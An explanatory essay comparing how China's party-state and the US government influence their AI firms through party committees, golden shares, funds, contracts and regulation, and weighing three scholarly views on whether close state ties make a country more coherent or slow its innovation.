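# State–firm fusion in China's AI sector and arm's-length relations in the United States

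## What is being compared: two states and their AI firms

When a government gains influence inside its artificial intelligence (AI) firms, the country may become a more unified power, a slower innovator, both, or neither. People ask about this mostly in China, where the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs (together, the party-state) keep party committees and small shareholdings with special rights in nominally private companies. The question also applies to the United States, where the government has mostly dealt with AI laboratories through contracts, published rules and the courts, but has moved closer to them since 2025.

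In both countries, private companies train the frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time. The US government therefore has to ask whether it can use these models, a question that did not arise with its first atomic bomb because a government programme built it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) describes frontier AI as the first technology of its importance that no government developed or incubated. That is probably too strong, since electric power also developed largely in private hands.

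### Poles and coherence

In international relations, a pole is a state strong enough to shape the system as one of its few main powers. A system with one such state is called unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. In the best-known account, *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz ranked states by population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. He insisted on judging states by all of these together, so a rich state with a weak army does not become a pole on wealth alone. He also treated each state as a single actor and set aside what happened inside it.

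Counting a capability as part of a state's strength assumes that the state can use it when it wants to. This assumption is mostly sound for an army, because the state owns the army. But in AI, firms own the chips and trained models and employ the engineers, and those firms have shareholders, foreign customers and opinions of their own. A laboratory that can refuse military work or move its research team abroad adds less to its home state's usable power than its technical results suggest.

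A state gains from having successful AI firms even when no official gives them orders. It taxes their profits, its army can buy their products, and its economy grows more productive as other businesses adopt those products. People who compare China and the United States disagree largely about how much of a country's strength in AI depends on command and how much comes simply from having successful firms at home.

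Coherence is the degree to which a state and its leading firms pursue one policy when their interests differ. When their interests align, as when a ministry wants more domestic chips and a chip designer wants more sales, the two will cooperate under almost any political system, so we learn nothing from their cooperation about the state's hold on the firm. The informative cases are those in which the state wanted a company to give up money, customers or staff, and the company either complied or refused. Divisions within the state also reduce coherence, since a firm can hardly follow one policy while two ministries press different ones on it.

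### Fusion and arm's length

A lever is any means by which a state can make a firm do something or stop doing it. Examples include fines, licences, purchase orders, board seats, and phone calls from officials the firm cannot risk displeasing.

In state–firm fusion, the state holds standing channels of influence inside nominally private firms. In an arm's-length relation, state and firm deal with each other as separate parties through contracts, published rules and courts. A standing channel is in place before the state needs it. For example, a state-appointed director attends routine board meetings and hears about product plans early. A regulator at arm's length has to open an inquiry, cite a rule and send a letter that the firm's lawyers can contest.

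In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash* (2022), the political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai call China's version of this arrangement party-state capitalism and identify it by two features. The party-state extends its authority in firms through changes in corporate governance and state-led financial instruments, and it sets political red lines that business people must not cross. As a result, they argue, outsiders can no longer tell where the party-state ends and the firm begins. They apply this mainly to large companies that work in strategic sectors, such as technology and communications, or make products with both civilian and military uses. Small businesses that sell within China are much less affected.

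The word "fusion" can describe either an arrangement or a foreigner's impression of one. *Party-state capitalism in China* (2021), an earlier article by the same three scholars, describes a backlash abroad, where officials see a "fusion of state and private interests" in China and fear for their own countries' security. A foreign government can hold that view about a company whose state shareholder never intervenes. The definition above covers the channels themselves, not how often officials use them.

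Fusion does not mean full state control. In *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, the legal scholars Cheng and Lim (2025) dispute the view that Chinese AI firms are instruments of the state. They argue that the state usually holds a minority stake, leaves daily business to the founders, and steers more through money than through commands. They drew on corporate constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, and concede that public material does not show every channel of influence. Their account is closer to Pearson's than it first appears, because a minority stake with a board seat still gives the state a standing channel inside the firm, even if the founder runs everything else. China and the United States are best thought of as being at different points on a scale from fusion to arm's-length relations, and both have moved along it.

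### The Chinese side

The party's Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee are at the top, with party leader Xi Jinping at the centre. Below them, party commissions set the direction in each field. Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs the commission for cyberspace, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang chairs the one for science and technology, which the party revived in 2023. The China analyst Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026) that real political power lies with the party, which exercises it by having state bodies report to these commissions or by keeping party committees inside the state bodies.

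The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the major development plans. Its 2017 plan for "new generation" AI set the goal of world leadership by 2030, and its 2025 "AI+" initiative aims to spread AI through the rest of the economy. Almost all binding rules on AI come from bodies one level below, five of which matter most.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates. Developers must file generative AI services with it, and the filing works as a clearance to operate. The CAC doubles as the office of the party's cyberspace commission, so it is a state regulator and a party organ at once.
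- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, coordinates AI policy across ministries. The leadership gave it that job after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it, and Sheehan cannot say quite how the coordination works.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses and much of the technical work on standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and advises the leadership on where the science is going.
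- The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls and other trade measures.

These bodies often act together. MIIT, for example, issued its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* jointly with the CAC, the NDRC, and the education and commerce ministries. The agencies also compete. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, explain that officials judge influence partly by the order in which agencies sign a regulation, because that ranking affects budgets and careers. By their account, the science ministry led on AI from 2017, the CAC overtook it during the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, and the NDRC rose after 2022 to become the second signatory on the rules for generative AI. "Beijing" therefore refers to a different balance of influence among agencies in each period.

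The armed forces answer to a separate party body, the Central Military Commission. They seek technology from commercial firms as well as defence contractors under military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its defence and civilian economies so that each can use the other's technology. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) describes a broader successor policy called "national strategic integration".

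Provinces and cities carry out much of what the central government announces, and do so in their own interest. They offer subsidies, tax breaks and grants, build technology parks, and compete to become the national hub. Liaoning, an old industrial province in the north-east, has a target of 100 billion yuan for its AI industry by 2027. Local officials can also influence companies, and their goals, such as attracting a famous company to their city, may differ from those of planners in Beijing.

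In AI, China's state-owned enterprises are mostly buyers and users, while private firms build most of the leading models. The science ministry has designated several private companies as "AI National Champions". A national champion is a firm that a government singles out to lead a field at home or to sell abroad. Ownership is a poor guide to how far a firm obeys the state. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argued in *Beyond Ownership* that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned firms, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest.

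Chinese firms can sue government agencies under the Administrative Litigation Law of 1989, but the courts work under party leadership and generally do not review decisions of party organs.

### The American side

The president directs federal agencies through executive orders, but an order can bind a private company only if it has some basis in statute or the Constitution. Several White House offices work on AI, including the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 encourages developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, for classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, but some in the industry fear that it will turn into licensing.

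The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but has no power to hold up a release. The department's export-control officials, by contrast, can forbid a sale abroad. Asia Society calls the general pattern an expertise–authority gap, in which the people who understand the models are not the people with the power to decide, and finds the same gap in China.

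The Defense Department, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, buys AI on a large scale. It also houses the National Security Agency, whose director also commands the military's cyber forces. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency has examined Anthropic's models in a classified setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

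Outside the executive branch, Congress writes the statutes and approves federal spending. Federal judges, who hold office for life, can block an agency that has gone beyond its statute, and companies routinely sue the government. The states pass their own laws, including laws on AI, which stand unless a federal statute displaces them. A firm that dislikes a demand from one part of this system can often find help in another. Elections add instability because each new administration replaces the senior officials who run the agencies.

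### The firms

Most of the large companies on both sides make most of their money from consumers and ordinary businesses, so they have interests that no ministry shares. For example, Alibaba's Qwen app began letting users shop for food in January 2026, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker. Several of the firms discussed below also release open weights, meaning they publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or adapt it.

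| Firm | Home | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | E-commerce and cloud group; maker of the Qwen models, many with open weights |
| Baidu | China | Search company; maker of the Ernie chatbot |
| Tencent | China | Messaging and games group behind WeChat; trains its own models |
| ByteDance | China | Owner of the video app Douyin and the Doubao assistant |
| Huawei | China | Telecoms manufacturer; designs AI chips and runs a cloud business |
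| DeepSeek | China | Startup with roots in the hedge fund High-Flyer; its R1 model of January 2025 brought it world attention |
| iFlytek | China | Speech-recognition specialist |
| SenseTime | China | Facial-recognition specialist |
| OpenAI | United States | Maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models |
| Anthropic | United States | Maker of the Claude models |
| Google | United States | Search and cloud group; its DeepMind laboratory makes the Gemini models |
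| Microsoft | United States | Software and cloud group; an early backer of OpenAI |
| Meta | United States | Social-media group; has published the weights of several models |
| xAI | United States | Elon Musk's AI company, maker of Grok |
| Nvidia | United States | Designer of the chips on which many laboratories train their models |

### Five questions for any lever

Five questions allow a comparison of the tools that states use to influence firms. A list of these tools would be a poor comparison, because a golden share and a subpoena have little in common except that a state can use both.

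1. Who holds it? A lever in the hands of a city government serves the city first, and the capital only when the two agree.
2. What can it compel? Some levers only stop things, as a ban does. Making a firm's engineers build something they do not want to build is a good deal harder.
3. How fast does it work? An official can telephone today, whereas a statute may take years.
4. Can a court stop it? Where a judge can, the firm has a reason to resist, and officials have a reason to ask for less.
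5. What does it cost the state that uses it? The bill may come as money, as investors who stay away, as engineers who leave, or as foreign governments that shut their markets.

Suppose a government department signs an ordinary procurement contract for a year's use of a language model to translate documents. The contract gives that department, but no other part of the state, power over the firm. The department can require whatever the firm agreed to, such as a certain level of accuracy or confidentiality. It can also forbid the firm to reuse the department's documents to train new models. Cheng and Lim describe tight restrictions of this kind on government data in China. The department has no such power over firms that don't bid.

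A contract takes months to tender but moves fairly quickly once signed. In the United States, a losing bidder can challenge the award before the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims, and a supplier can sue for payment. China's Government Procurement Law lets a supplier complain to the finance authorities and then go to court. A firm that wants nothing to do with the department has little need for these remedies, since it can decline to bid. The state spends very little beyond the contract price and some staff time.

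Taken alone, the contract is a nearly pure case of arm's-length dealing, and both governments sign thousands of them. But the government usually has other dealings with the firm. Cheng and Lim study the Chinese state as investor, regulator and procurer, and one company may deal with it in all three roles at once. A developer that would otherwise turn down a city's translation job may hesitate if the city's investment fund holds some of its shares. An American chip designer negotiating with the Pentagon may also be waiting for an export licence from the Commerce Department. The relation is at arm's length if the firm can refuse and lose only the sale. If refusing would also put its funding, filing or licence at risk, the government has a second source of leverage, and the five questions have to be asked of that too.

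## Three views of what close state ties do

Most writers on the Chinese state and its companies take one of three positions on what fusion does. Some think it makes a country act more as a unit. Others think it makes the country's firms less inventive, which could also be true. A third group thinks people exaggerate the contrast with the United States, and that fusion is a poor predictor of how a country's firms will behave. The groups disagree partly because they read different sources, since planning documents are full of commands while procurement contracts contain many bargains.

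### View one: fusion makes a state more coherent

Chinese officials call their way of concentrating effort the "new national system". The old system was the mobilisation that began in the 1950s, in which the state gathered scientists, factories and money to build an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a satellite. The new one keeps central direction of priority projects but relies on markets and private companies for much of the work. At a Politburo session in April 2025, Xi said that AI development must make full use of this system, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (2025), an analysis from a Washington research group that is wary of Beijing. The case for the system runs like this:

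1. Some goals in AI, such as a domestic supply of advanced chips, need more money and patience than any company will commit for its own profit.
2. A party-state with standing channels into firms can put many of them to work on such a goal and hold them to it.
3. Through the same channels it can pass civilian technology to the armed forces without waiting for a supplier to volunteer.
4. It can also stop a firm from selling technology, data or the company itself to foreigners when the sale would enrich the owners and harm the country.
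5. A state that can do these things will more often get a single policy out of its firms when their interests diverge from its own. It is therefore more coherent.

The historical support comes from China's record of catching up. Xia (2026), in *Why China Succeeds*, credits that record to "state capability", the Communist Party's capacity to organise people and carry out decisions, which it built up during its revolutionary wars. Xia, an economist at Peking University, writes as an admirer. By his account, the party first used this capacity to build heavy industry, schools and the nuclear programme under central planning. After 1978 it introduced markets into the planned economy without dismantling the plan, drawing on the factories, administrators and trained workers left from the planning decades.

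Xia traces the habit of central command to the flooding of the Yellow River. A breach upstream endangered the tribes below, and no tribe could hold back the water alone, so chiefs accepted a common leader who could direct labour along the whole river. Advanced chips pose a similar problem, since a gap in one part of the supply chain holds up everyone else. But every tribe wanted to prevent floods, so we can learn little from the story about coherence, which concerns cases where interests differ. The nuclear programme is a weak precedent for the same reason, because the state employed the scientists and owned the laboratories, and no shareholder stood to gain from selling the design abroad.

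The Jamestown Foundation's evidence is closer to AI. On 3 June 2025 the industry ministry, MIIT, met to put Xi's instructions into practice. It planned work on computing power, large models and their use in factories, technical standards, and tax and financial support for specialised firms. The foundation describes a bargain forming around such programmes, in which companies get capital, contracts and state data, and in return share their own data, follow procurement standards and fit their research to state priorities. Under a 2025 plan on intellectual property, for example, firms that take part in major state projects must contribute proprietary technology to national pools and accept centralised arbitration.

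These documents show what officials intend. The intellectual-property rule applies to firms that join a state project, so a company can apparently keep its technology to itself by staying out. The foundation's claim that companies like DeepSeek will increasingly work under "quasi-public obligations" is a forecast. Its evidence about DeepSeek itself is praise rather than an order. State media held the company up as a model in April 2025, during the launch of the Private Economy Promotion Law.

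The military argument depends on civilian and defence uses of AI being hard to separate, and the foundation thinks the Chinese system blurs the line between them by design. Computing centres, open models and business software can all serve state goals, which weakens American export controls that depend on identifying a particular user or use. Pearson and colleagues, who are critical of the arrangement, agree that foreign governments are sometimes right to count Chinese firms of every ownership type among the state's security resources.

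This view depends mostly on the claim that a channel into a firm makes the firm obey even when obeying would hurt it. Opponents have evidence against this from state-owned companies, where the state's channels are widest. In March 2010 the agency that holds the central government's companies ordered 78 of them to leave the property market, which was not their main business, because the leadership wanted to rein in house prices. Milhaupt and Zheng report that by December 2012 fewer than a quarter had left and many had expanded their property business. The same agency planned to fold about two dozen small state companies into one holding company, but they resisted, and a year after it opened the holding company had acquired only one of them.

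A defender of the new national system can answer that both failures happened before Xi consolidated power, and that property never had the standing AI has now. This is fair, but it implies that the channels were not enough by themselves and that obedience also depended on how much the leader cared.

The other reply is that no single planner seems to be directing resources in China. Cities compete for AI companies partly because the party judges their officials on growth and technical progress. Cheng and Lim, who generally defend the Chinese approach, concede that this competition has produced duplicated industrial parks, underused facilities and shortages of skilled staff. Funding also comes from many sources. Singer and Sheehan (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) count an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018. They also find that Chinese startups' share of global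 equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, and that private and foreign investors supplied a substantial part of the money behind the 2017 plan. Scattered investment may, however, suit a young technology better than concentrated investment would.

### View two: fusion slows innovation

This view draws its account of the state's motives from work on party-state capitalism, which Pearson and colleagues say emerged in China from about 2010. Before then, China had a familiar kind of state capitalism, in which the state owned or invested in companies alongside a growing private sector. In their account, the leadership then became unsure of its economic model, was alarmed by the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and saw more threats at home and abroad. It began to put managing risk and political control over firms ahead of rapid growth. Rithmire (2020), in an early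 version of the thesis, also counts politicised dealings with foreign capital as a sign of the change. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai (2023) argue in *The State and Capitalism in China* that the state expects markets themselves to serve party-state ends.

The argument from there to slower innovation has six steps:

1. The party-state cares most about its own survival, so it chooses control over growth when the two conflict.
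2. Founders cannot tell in advance what officials will punish, so they avoid projects that might offend, including some of the most original.
3. Officials who hand out money and contracts favour safe or well-connected firms over better ones.
4. Able people who dislike these conditions leave the country, or stay and stop proposing unusual ideas.
5. Foreign governments cannot tell the firm from the state, so they shut the firm out of markets, capital and advanced technology.
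6. Each of these costs falls on innovation, and together they outweigh what the state's support adds.

In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains why founders face such uncertainty. She describes Chinese regulation of technology companies as hierarchical, volatile and fragile. Agencies hold back while the top leadership seems to favour an industry. When the leadership's signals change, agencies rush to show loyalty and regulate too harshly, as they did in the crackdown of 2020–22, and the leadership then has to reassure investors. Founders are therefore more at risk from sudden changes in how strict the rules are, which can happen within weeks, than from strict rules themselves.

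Zhang's work supports the claim that political risk is high in China's technology sector in general, but casts some doubt on whether it has been high in AI. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she argues that China's AI rules are more lenient than they look and send companies a pro-growth signal. She thinks that this could give Chinese firms a short-term advantage, but she worries about accidents.

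In *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), Yasheng Huang, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks at the civil service examination that Chinese emperors used for some thirteen centuries. EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology. The examination drew the most capable men into the state and had them study the same texts for years, which left few people outside government with the education and independence to try something different. In a talk presented by China Books Review, Huang discussed China's shift from dynamism to stagnation after the examination began. Research Features' *Enduring influence of EAST on Chinese society* applies the thesis to the present and warns that today's politics echo restrictive practices that could hold back Chinese technology.

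Xia takes the opposite view of the examination, arguing that it opened office to talent regardless of birth and made imperial China an "open society". Huang and Xia can both be right, since a system can choose people fairly and still narrow what they think about. A reviewer in the Taipei Times (2024) calls Huang's assessment of China's past and present ambitious, "if sometimes overly so". Thirteen centuries of examinations are distant evidence about a company that trains language models, so Huang's argument is better read as a reason to expect trouble than as a measurement of it.

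The evidence that officials pick the wrong firms is recent. In *DeepSeek's success masks China's weakening innovation model*, MERICS predicts that government guidance funds, which use state money to draw private investment into chosen industries, will continue to allocate money on political grounds, and that private companies will keep struggling to get loans. The institute says that DeepSeek and five other celebrated Hangzhou startups benefited from China's innovation policies, but that none of them came up through state procurement or guidance funds. The economist George Magnus takes a similar view in *China's innovation paradox* (2025), describing DeepSeek as an isolated case of excellence in a country whose AI developers "can only achieve so much" without more political freedom and more flexible institutions.

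DeepSeek is evidence for both sides. The state did not pick it, which counts against officials' judgement. But it still grew to world prominence under party rule, which counts against the idea that party rule stifles such companies. We would need to know how many others never started, and nobody can count those directly.

Foreign retaliation is the best-documented part of the case. Pearson and colleagues explain it with the security dilemma, an idea from the study of arms races. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours cannot be sure of its intentions and arm in response, which leaves the first state less safe than before. Here, the party tightens its hold on domestic companies to feel secure, foreign governments see a new capability that Beijing might use against them, and they restrict the companies. The European Commission described Chinese firms' activities in developed democracies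 as a "reciprocal benefit" in 2016, and within three years it saw them as a major security liability.

The backlash is concentrated in rich democracies, so a firm that loses customers there may still sell to most of the world. It is also unclear how much of the retaliation resulted from fusion. Pearson and her co-authors attribute it to changes inside China's economy, but governments also restrict technology to rivals because they are rivals, and Washington might have kept advanced chips from China even if its firms had dealt with the state at arm's length. If so, the restrictions result from the rivalry rather than from fusion. Pearson and her co-authors are explaining international insecurity, and they mention innovation only in passing, saying that the party's larger role threatens to alienate the private capitalists on whom growth and innovation have depended.

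Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, rejects the most important premise, that political control and invention cannot coexist for long. She calls China's approach "smart authoritarianism", which Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Rise of Smart Authoritarianism in China* explains as a strategy for keeping political dominance while limiting the economic damage of repression. Such a government can censor political speech and leave engineers alone. In *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, Lind (2025) warns that Western democracies "cannot simply assume that they will come out on top". The history that Singer and Sheehan trace fits her account fairly well, because the balance between control and growth in Chinese AI policy has shifted with the leadership's view of China's technological and economic strength.

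Another reply accepts that China is weak at breakthroughs but holds that this matters little. According to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, the Chinese scholar Huang Ping thinks that China is better at applying inventions (going "from 1 to 10") than at making them (going "from 0 to 1"), and that huge state spending on basic research is therefore uneconomic. This view also gives the planners little support, because the new national system is meant partly to produce original breakthroughs at home.

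Defenders of view two can reply that officials can withdraw leniency as easily as they grant it. A founder planning ten years of research has to guess at the politics of all ten, and leniency this year doesn't guarantee it in the other nine. Lind's argument is strongest if companies believe the leniency will last.

### View three: the contrast is overdrawn

The third position begins with company law and finance, where the line between state and private business is hard to find in either country. Its steps are these:

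1. A state's shareholding in a firm is a poor guide to its control over that firm.
2. Large Chinese firms of every ownership type prosper by getting close to officials, and influence runs from firms to the state as well as from the state to firms.
3. In AI, the Chinese state works mainly through investment, regulation and purchases, and companies bargain with it over all of them.
4. The American state has also steered private firms for decades, through defence money, purchasing and investment funds.
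5. The two countries therefore differ in degree and in method, and the contrast between fusion and arm's length does not predict which will be stronger, faster or more united.

Using public records, Milhaupt and Zheng found that 95 of the people who founded or controlled China's 100 largest private companies belonged or had belonged to party-state bodies such as people's congresses, as did eight of the ten who ran the largest internet firms. These bodies have little formal power, but membership signals to banks and regulators that a business has political connections, and it may deter local officials who want a share of the profits.

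Private firms also receive the kind of state support that people associate with state-owned ones. Geely, a private carmaker, received $141 million in subsidies in 2011, equal to more than half of its net profit. Milhaupt and Zheng call this pattern state capture, a term they use for everything from bribery to alliances in which a company's fortunes and the government's goals become hard to tell apart. On their account, a company with a party-connected founder may be using the state at least as much as the state is using it.

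Their American comparison is General Motors. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced out the company's chief executive by threatening to withhold bailout money, and by June the government was acquiring a 60 percent stake. No statute gave the president a say in who ran General Motors, but he could force the change because the company needed money that only the government would lend.

Cheng and Lim apply this approach to AI by examining the Chinese state's roles as investor, regulator and procurer in turn. They think that the state as investor prefers small stakes because these let companies adapt quickly and draw less suspicion abroad.

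As a regulator, the state steers the industry through funding and selective enforcement. Shenzhen sets aside up to 500 million yuan a year for research on AI models and their training. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who would be liable for an accident. By 2024 Baidu had more than 400 there, and that year one hit a pedestrian, which set off a debate about safety and insurance. Companies also help write the rules. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has used his seat on a national advisory body to press for laws that favour self-driving cars, and engineers from SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba and Huawei have worked on national AI standards.

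The Chinese state appears to give its suppliers less than outsiders suppose. Earlier researchers found that Chinese firms become more innovative after winning police contracts, and attributed this to the firms' access to surveillance data. Cheng and Lim examined the contracts themselves. When the facial-recognition company Yitu supplied a railway police bureau, it had to hand over its source code and tools, keep no copy, and delete the bureau's data. Huawei's contract to run a cloud service for the Sichuan provincial government carries a penalty of 30 percent of the contract's value if the company fails to return and destroy the data. Cheng and Lim conclude that custom engineering work and government money probably explain the new patents more than data does. They cannot rule out informal sharing, which contracts would not record. They also concede that dependence on the state can hurt firms.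 SenseTime's revenue fell by 10.6 percent in 2023 as income from city projects shrank and public customers left bills unpaid.

*America Inc.?* (2014), by Linda Weiss, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, makes the fullest case on the American side. Weiss attributes the United States' capacity for transformative innovation to its "national security state", a complex of agencies, programmes and public–private hybrids that grew up around permanent preparation for war and the pursuit of technological supremacy. It includes the Pentagon and the CIA, as well as civilian bodies such as the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. IBM built up its skill in computers partly by working on SAGE, an air-defence system, and Google Earth grew out of work supported by In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that the CIA pays for. Weiss calls the relation "governed interdependence".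 The agencies help to create a commercial industry because they want to buy from it, and the companies accept some direction in return for money and a first customer.

Weiss fits poorly with the others who hold this view. If the American security agencies did so much for innovation, then close state ties can speed it up, which is nearer to the first view than to the idea that such ties make little difference. Her history also leaves open whether the same results needed a security state. The Times Higher Education reviewer of *America Inc?* complains of "a dearth of critical analysis" and asks whether a long-term innovation policy could work without a security state. The studies of China also differ somewhat. Milhaupt and Zheng think no large Chinese firm is truly autonomous from the government, while Cheng and Lim stress how much autonomy founders keep.

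View three depends most on the idea that arrangements that look alike in ordinary times will also work alike in a dispute. Opponents can accept that both governments subsidise, buy from and persuade companies, but still object that a company that refuses faces different consequences in each country. General Motors had asked Washington for help, and the government sold its last shares in the company in 2013. A startup that turns down In-Q-Tel loses a potential investor. A Chinese firm that crosses one of the party's red lines has no comparable exit, because the party also stands above the regulators, the state banks and the courts. Milhaupt and Zheng themselves leave room for this objection. They write that every state limits what owners can do with a company, but that the intrusion is particularly acute where the state does not keep to clear and neutrally enforced rules.

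Holders of the third view reply that American firms also depend on the government in several ways at once. According to press reports that Cheng and Lim cite, more than thirty people with ties to SpaceX, Tesla, Anduril and similar companies took jobs after January 2025 in agencies that regulate those companies or buy from them. These moves show firms influencing the state, and Washington's actions since then test how much the state influences firms. Whether an American company can still refuse the government and lose only the sale has to be judged case by case.

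### Where the predictions differ

Much of the everyday evidence fits all three views. When a company takes a subsidy, wins a state contract and grows, the planner sees coordination, the sceptic sees a favoured firm crowding out a better one, and the company lawyer sees a bargain that could also have been made in the United States. The views differ on what firms do under pressure and on what would have happened without the state. None of these writers addresses all five points below, so several entries extend their arguments to questions they did not ask.

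| | View one: more coherent | View two: slower innovation | View three: overdrawn contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control inside firms | Party committees and state directors change major decisions, including ones that founders care about | Control works mostly through caution, and its main effect is on projects that founders never start | Founders run the business and bargain with the state; American agencies have comparable influence as funders and customers |
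| Military transfer | The armed forces get the best civilian AI quickly, even from reluctant firms | Officials favour safe suppliers, while the strongest firms keep their distance to protect foreign sales | Both militaries depend on willing private suppliers and ordinary contracts |
| State orders | Chinese firms carry out costly orders promptly, and American firms resist them | Chinese firms comply, but founders, staff and money move abroad ahead of the next order | Firms in both countries negotiate, delay and comply in part |
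| Speed of innovation | Fusion speeds up work on the state's priorities | Work slows most where political control is tightest, and the best firms emerge outside state programmes | Speed depends on money, talent and demand more than on the form of state ties |
| Unity of state and firms | China acts as one more often than the United States, above all when interests conflict | Open disputes are rare, but private interests still diverge and foreign governments become more hostile | Neither country acts as one: Chinese cities and ministries compete, as American agencies, states and courts do |

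## Party committees, golden shares and state funds inside Chinese AI firms

The party-state has three standing channels into nominally private companies: party organisations among the staff, small shareholdings with special rights, and funds that invest public money. The three views of fusion differ on how often these channels change decisions founders care about.

### Party committees

A party committee is an organisation of Communist Party members inside a company; smaller ones are called cells or branches. The party's constitution tells members to form an organisation wherever three or more of them work together, a rule that the writer Douglas Lucas traces to 1925. The Company Law requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities, a duty Lucas dates to 1993. Kai von Carnap, a researcher at the University of Trier, agrees that the Company Law has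 dealt with party organisations since 1993, but writes that only an amendment of 2005 made them compulsory.

By either date, the duty is older than Xi's leadership, and it reached foreign companies early. Motorola's office in Tianjin had a cell within four years of the 1993 law, and Walmart's in Shenzhen had one about a decade later. Many private firms ignored the rule. Under Xi, officials enforced it more strictly and gave the party a larger role in corporate governance. In 2018 regulators revised the governance code for listed companies. Many privately owned companies then wrote party provisions into their charters, according to the legal scholar Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin, whose work Lucas cites.

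Much of a committee's work is routine. According to the data company Sayari, members meet to study party-approved political theory and take on other activities when party offices ask. Von Carnap lists regulatory compliance, ideological teaching for the workforce and loyalty checks among committees' tasks. He counts at least seven types of cell, from shop-floor groups to board-level units, and a large company can have hundreds in total. The party's case for them is partly commercial. The business scholar Ma Jun and a co-author argue in *Inside the Communist Party's Private Sector Push* (2021), an essay in the state-owned Shanghai outlet Sixth Tone, that a branch gives owners a channel to policymakers and earlier news of policy, and helps them recruit able staff.

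The same essay asserts that party organisations in private firms take no part in daily operations or decisions. This seems formally correct, because a firm's duty to host a committee does not give the committee the board's powers. Directors and shareholders still approve the budget, choose the chief executive and decide which products to build. But von Carnap writes that some cells are used to steer executive decisions. Foreign executives complained in 2017 of growing pressure over operations, investment and access to technology. According to Lucas, companies sometimes rebuffed this pressure and sometimes did not.

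These accounts are compatible if a committee's influence depends on who sits on it and what the company's charter allows. A party secretary who is also a senior executive can raise the party's concerns in any decision they help make, while a secretary from the personnel department may do little beyond organising study sessions. Charter provisions make a committee's influence more formal. One European executive whose company operated in China told Reuters in 2017, "Once it is part of the governance, they have direct rights."

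A committee also passes information upwards, since it answers to the party organisation above it, often in the local district. A founder who dislikes its requests cannot challenge them in court, because Chinese courts generally do not review party organs. He can refuse, but has to wonder whether that will affect his next licence or subsidy. For the state, the main drawback of this channel is the loss of foreign goodwill. In 2017 a German industry chamber warned that its member companies might leave China if attempts to influence them continued.

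### How common committees are

Published figures for party organisations in private firms run from under half to nearly all. They mostly conflict because they count different things.

Enterprises had 1.692 million party organisations at the end of 2025, according to the party's latest annual statistical bulletin, Xinhua's *中国共产党党内统计公报* (2026). That total includes state-owned enterprises, and the bulletin has no separate figure for private firms. Earlier releases gave separate figures for "non-public" enterprises. At the end of 2017, party organisations covered 73.1 percent of them, according to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media in English. A later release put party organisations in nearly 1.59 million such enterprises, according to China Daily's *CPC members exceed 90 million*.

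China had 15.6 million private firms in 2018, according to *Party Committees in the Private Sector*, an analysis by MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's former research arm. The 1.59 million with party organizations are only about a tenth of that total. The official figure of 73.1 percent must therefore exclude most registered companies, presumably those too small to have three party members.

MacroPolo prefers a long-running survey by the party-led federation that represents private business. In 2018, 48.3 percent of the 3,973 firms surveyed had a party organisation, up from 35.6 percent in 2012. This is also too high nationally if the official count is roughly right, so the sample probably over-represents established companies. Of the firms without a party organisation, 84 percent gave too few party members as the reason. Von Carnap gives the highest numbers, citing official figures of 1.6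 million cells in private companies by 2023, average coverage above 90 percent, and estimates close to 100 percent for technology. The 1.6 million probably includes cells in state-owned companies, because it is very close to the party's total for all enterprises.

Company size is a better guide than the national average to whether an AI firm has a party organisation. MacroPolo found party organisations in 92.4 percent of the 500 largest private companies in 2019, so we can assume that Alibaba, Tencent and their peers have them. Startups are harder to judge, but few would be exempt for having too few party members. MacroPolo put party members at about 6.6 percent of the population, and at that rate a laboratory with 150 employees would have about ten, more than three times the minimum for a party organisation. Laboratories also hire recent graduates, and students made up 822,000 of the 2.09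 million people who joined the party in 2025.

Party membership is less common among the people in charge. In February 2025, The Wire China, a business publication, listed 52 leaders of Chinese AI. Seven were party members, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), and six of those were officials or laboratory directors rather than company heads.

### Golden shares

A golden share, officially called a "special management share", is a small state shareholding, often 1 percent, that carries special rights. The Communist Party proposed the idea in 2013 for state-owned media companies that it was restructuring. These companies were going to take in outside capital, and the party wanted to keep its say over what they published after its ownership shrank. The state later used golden shares to buy into private companies that it had never owned.

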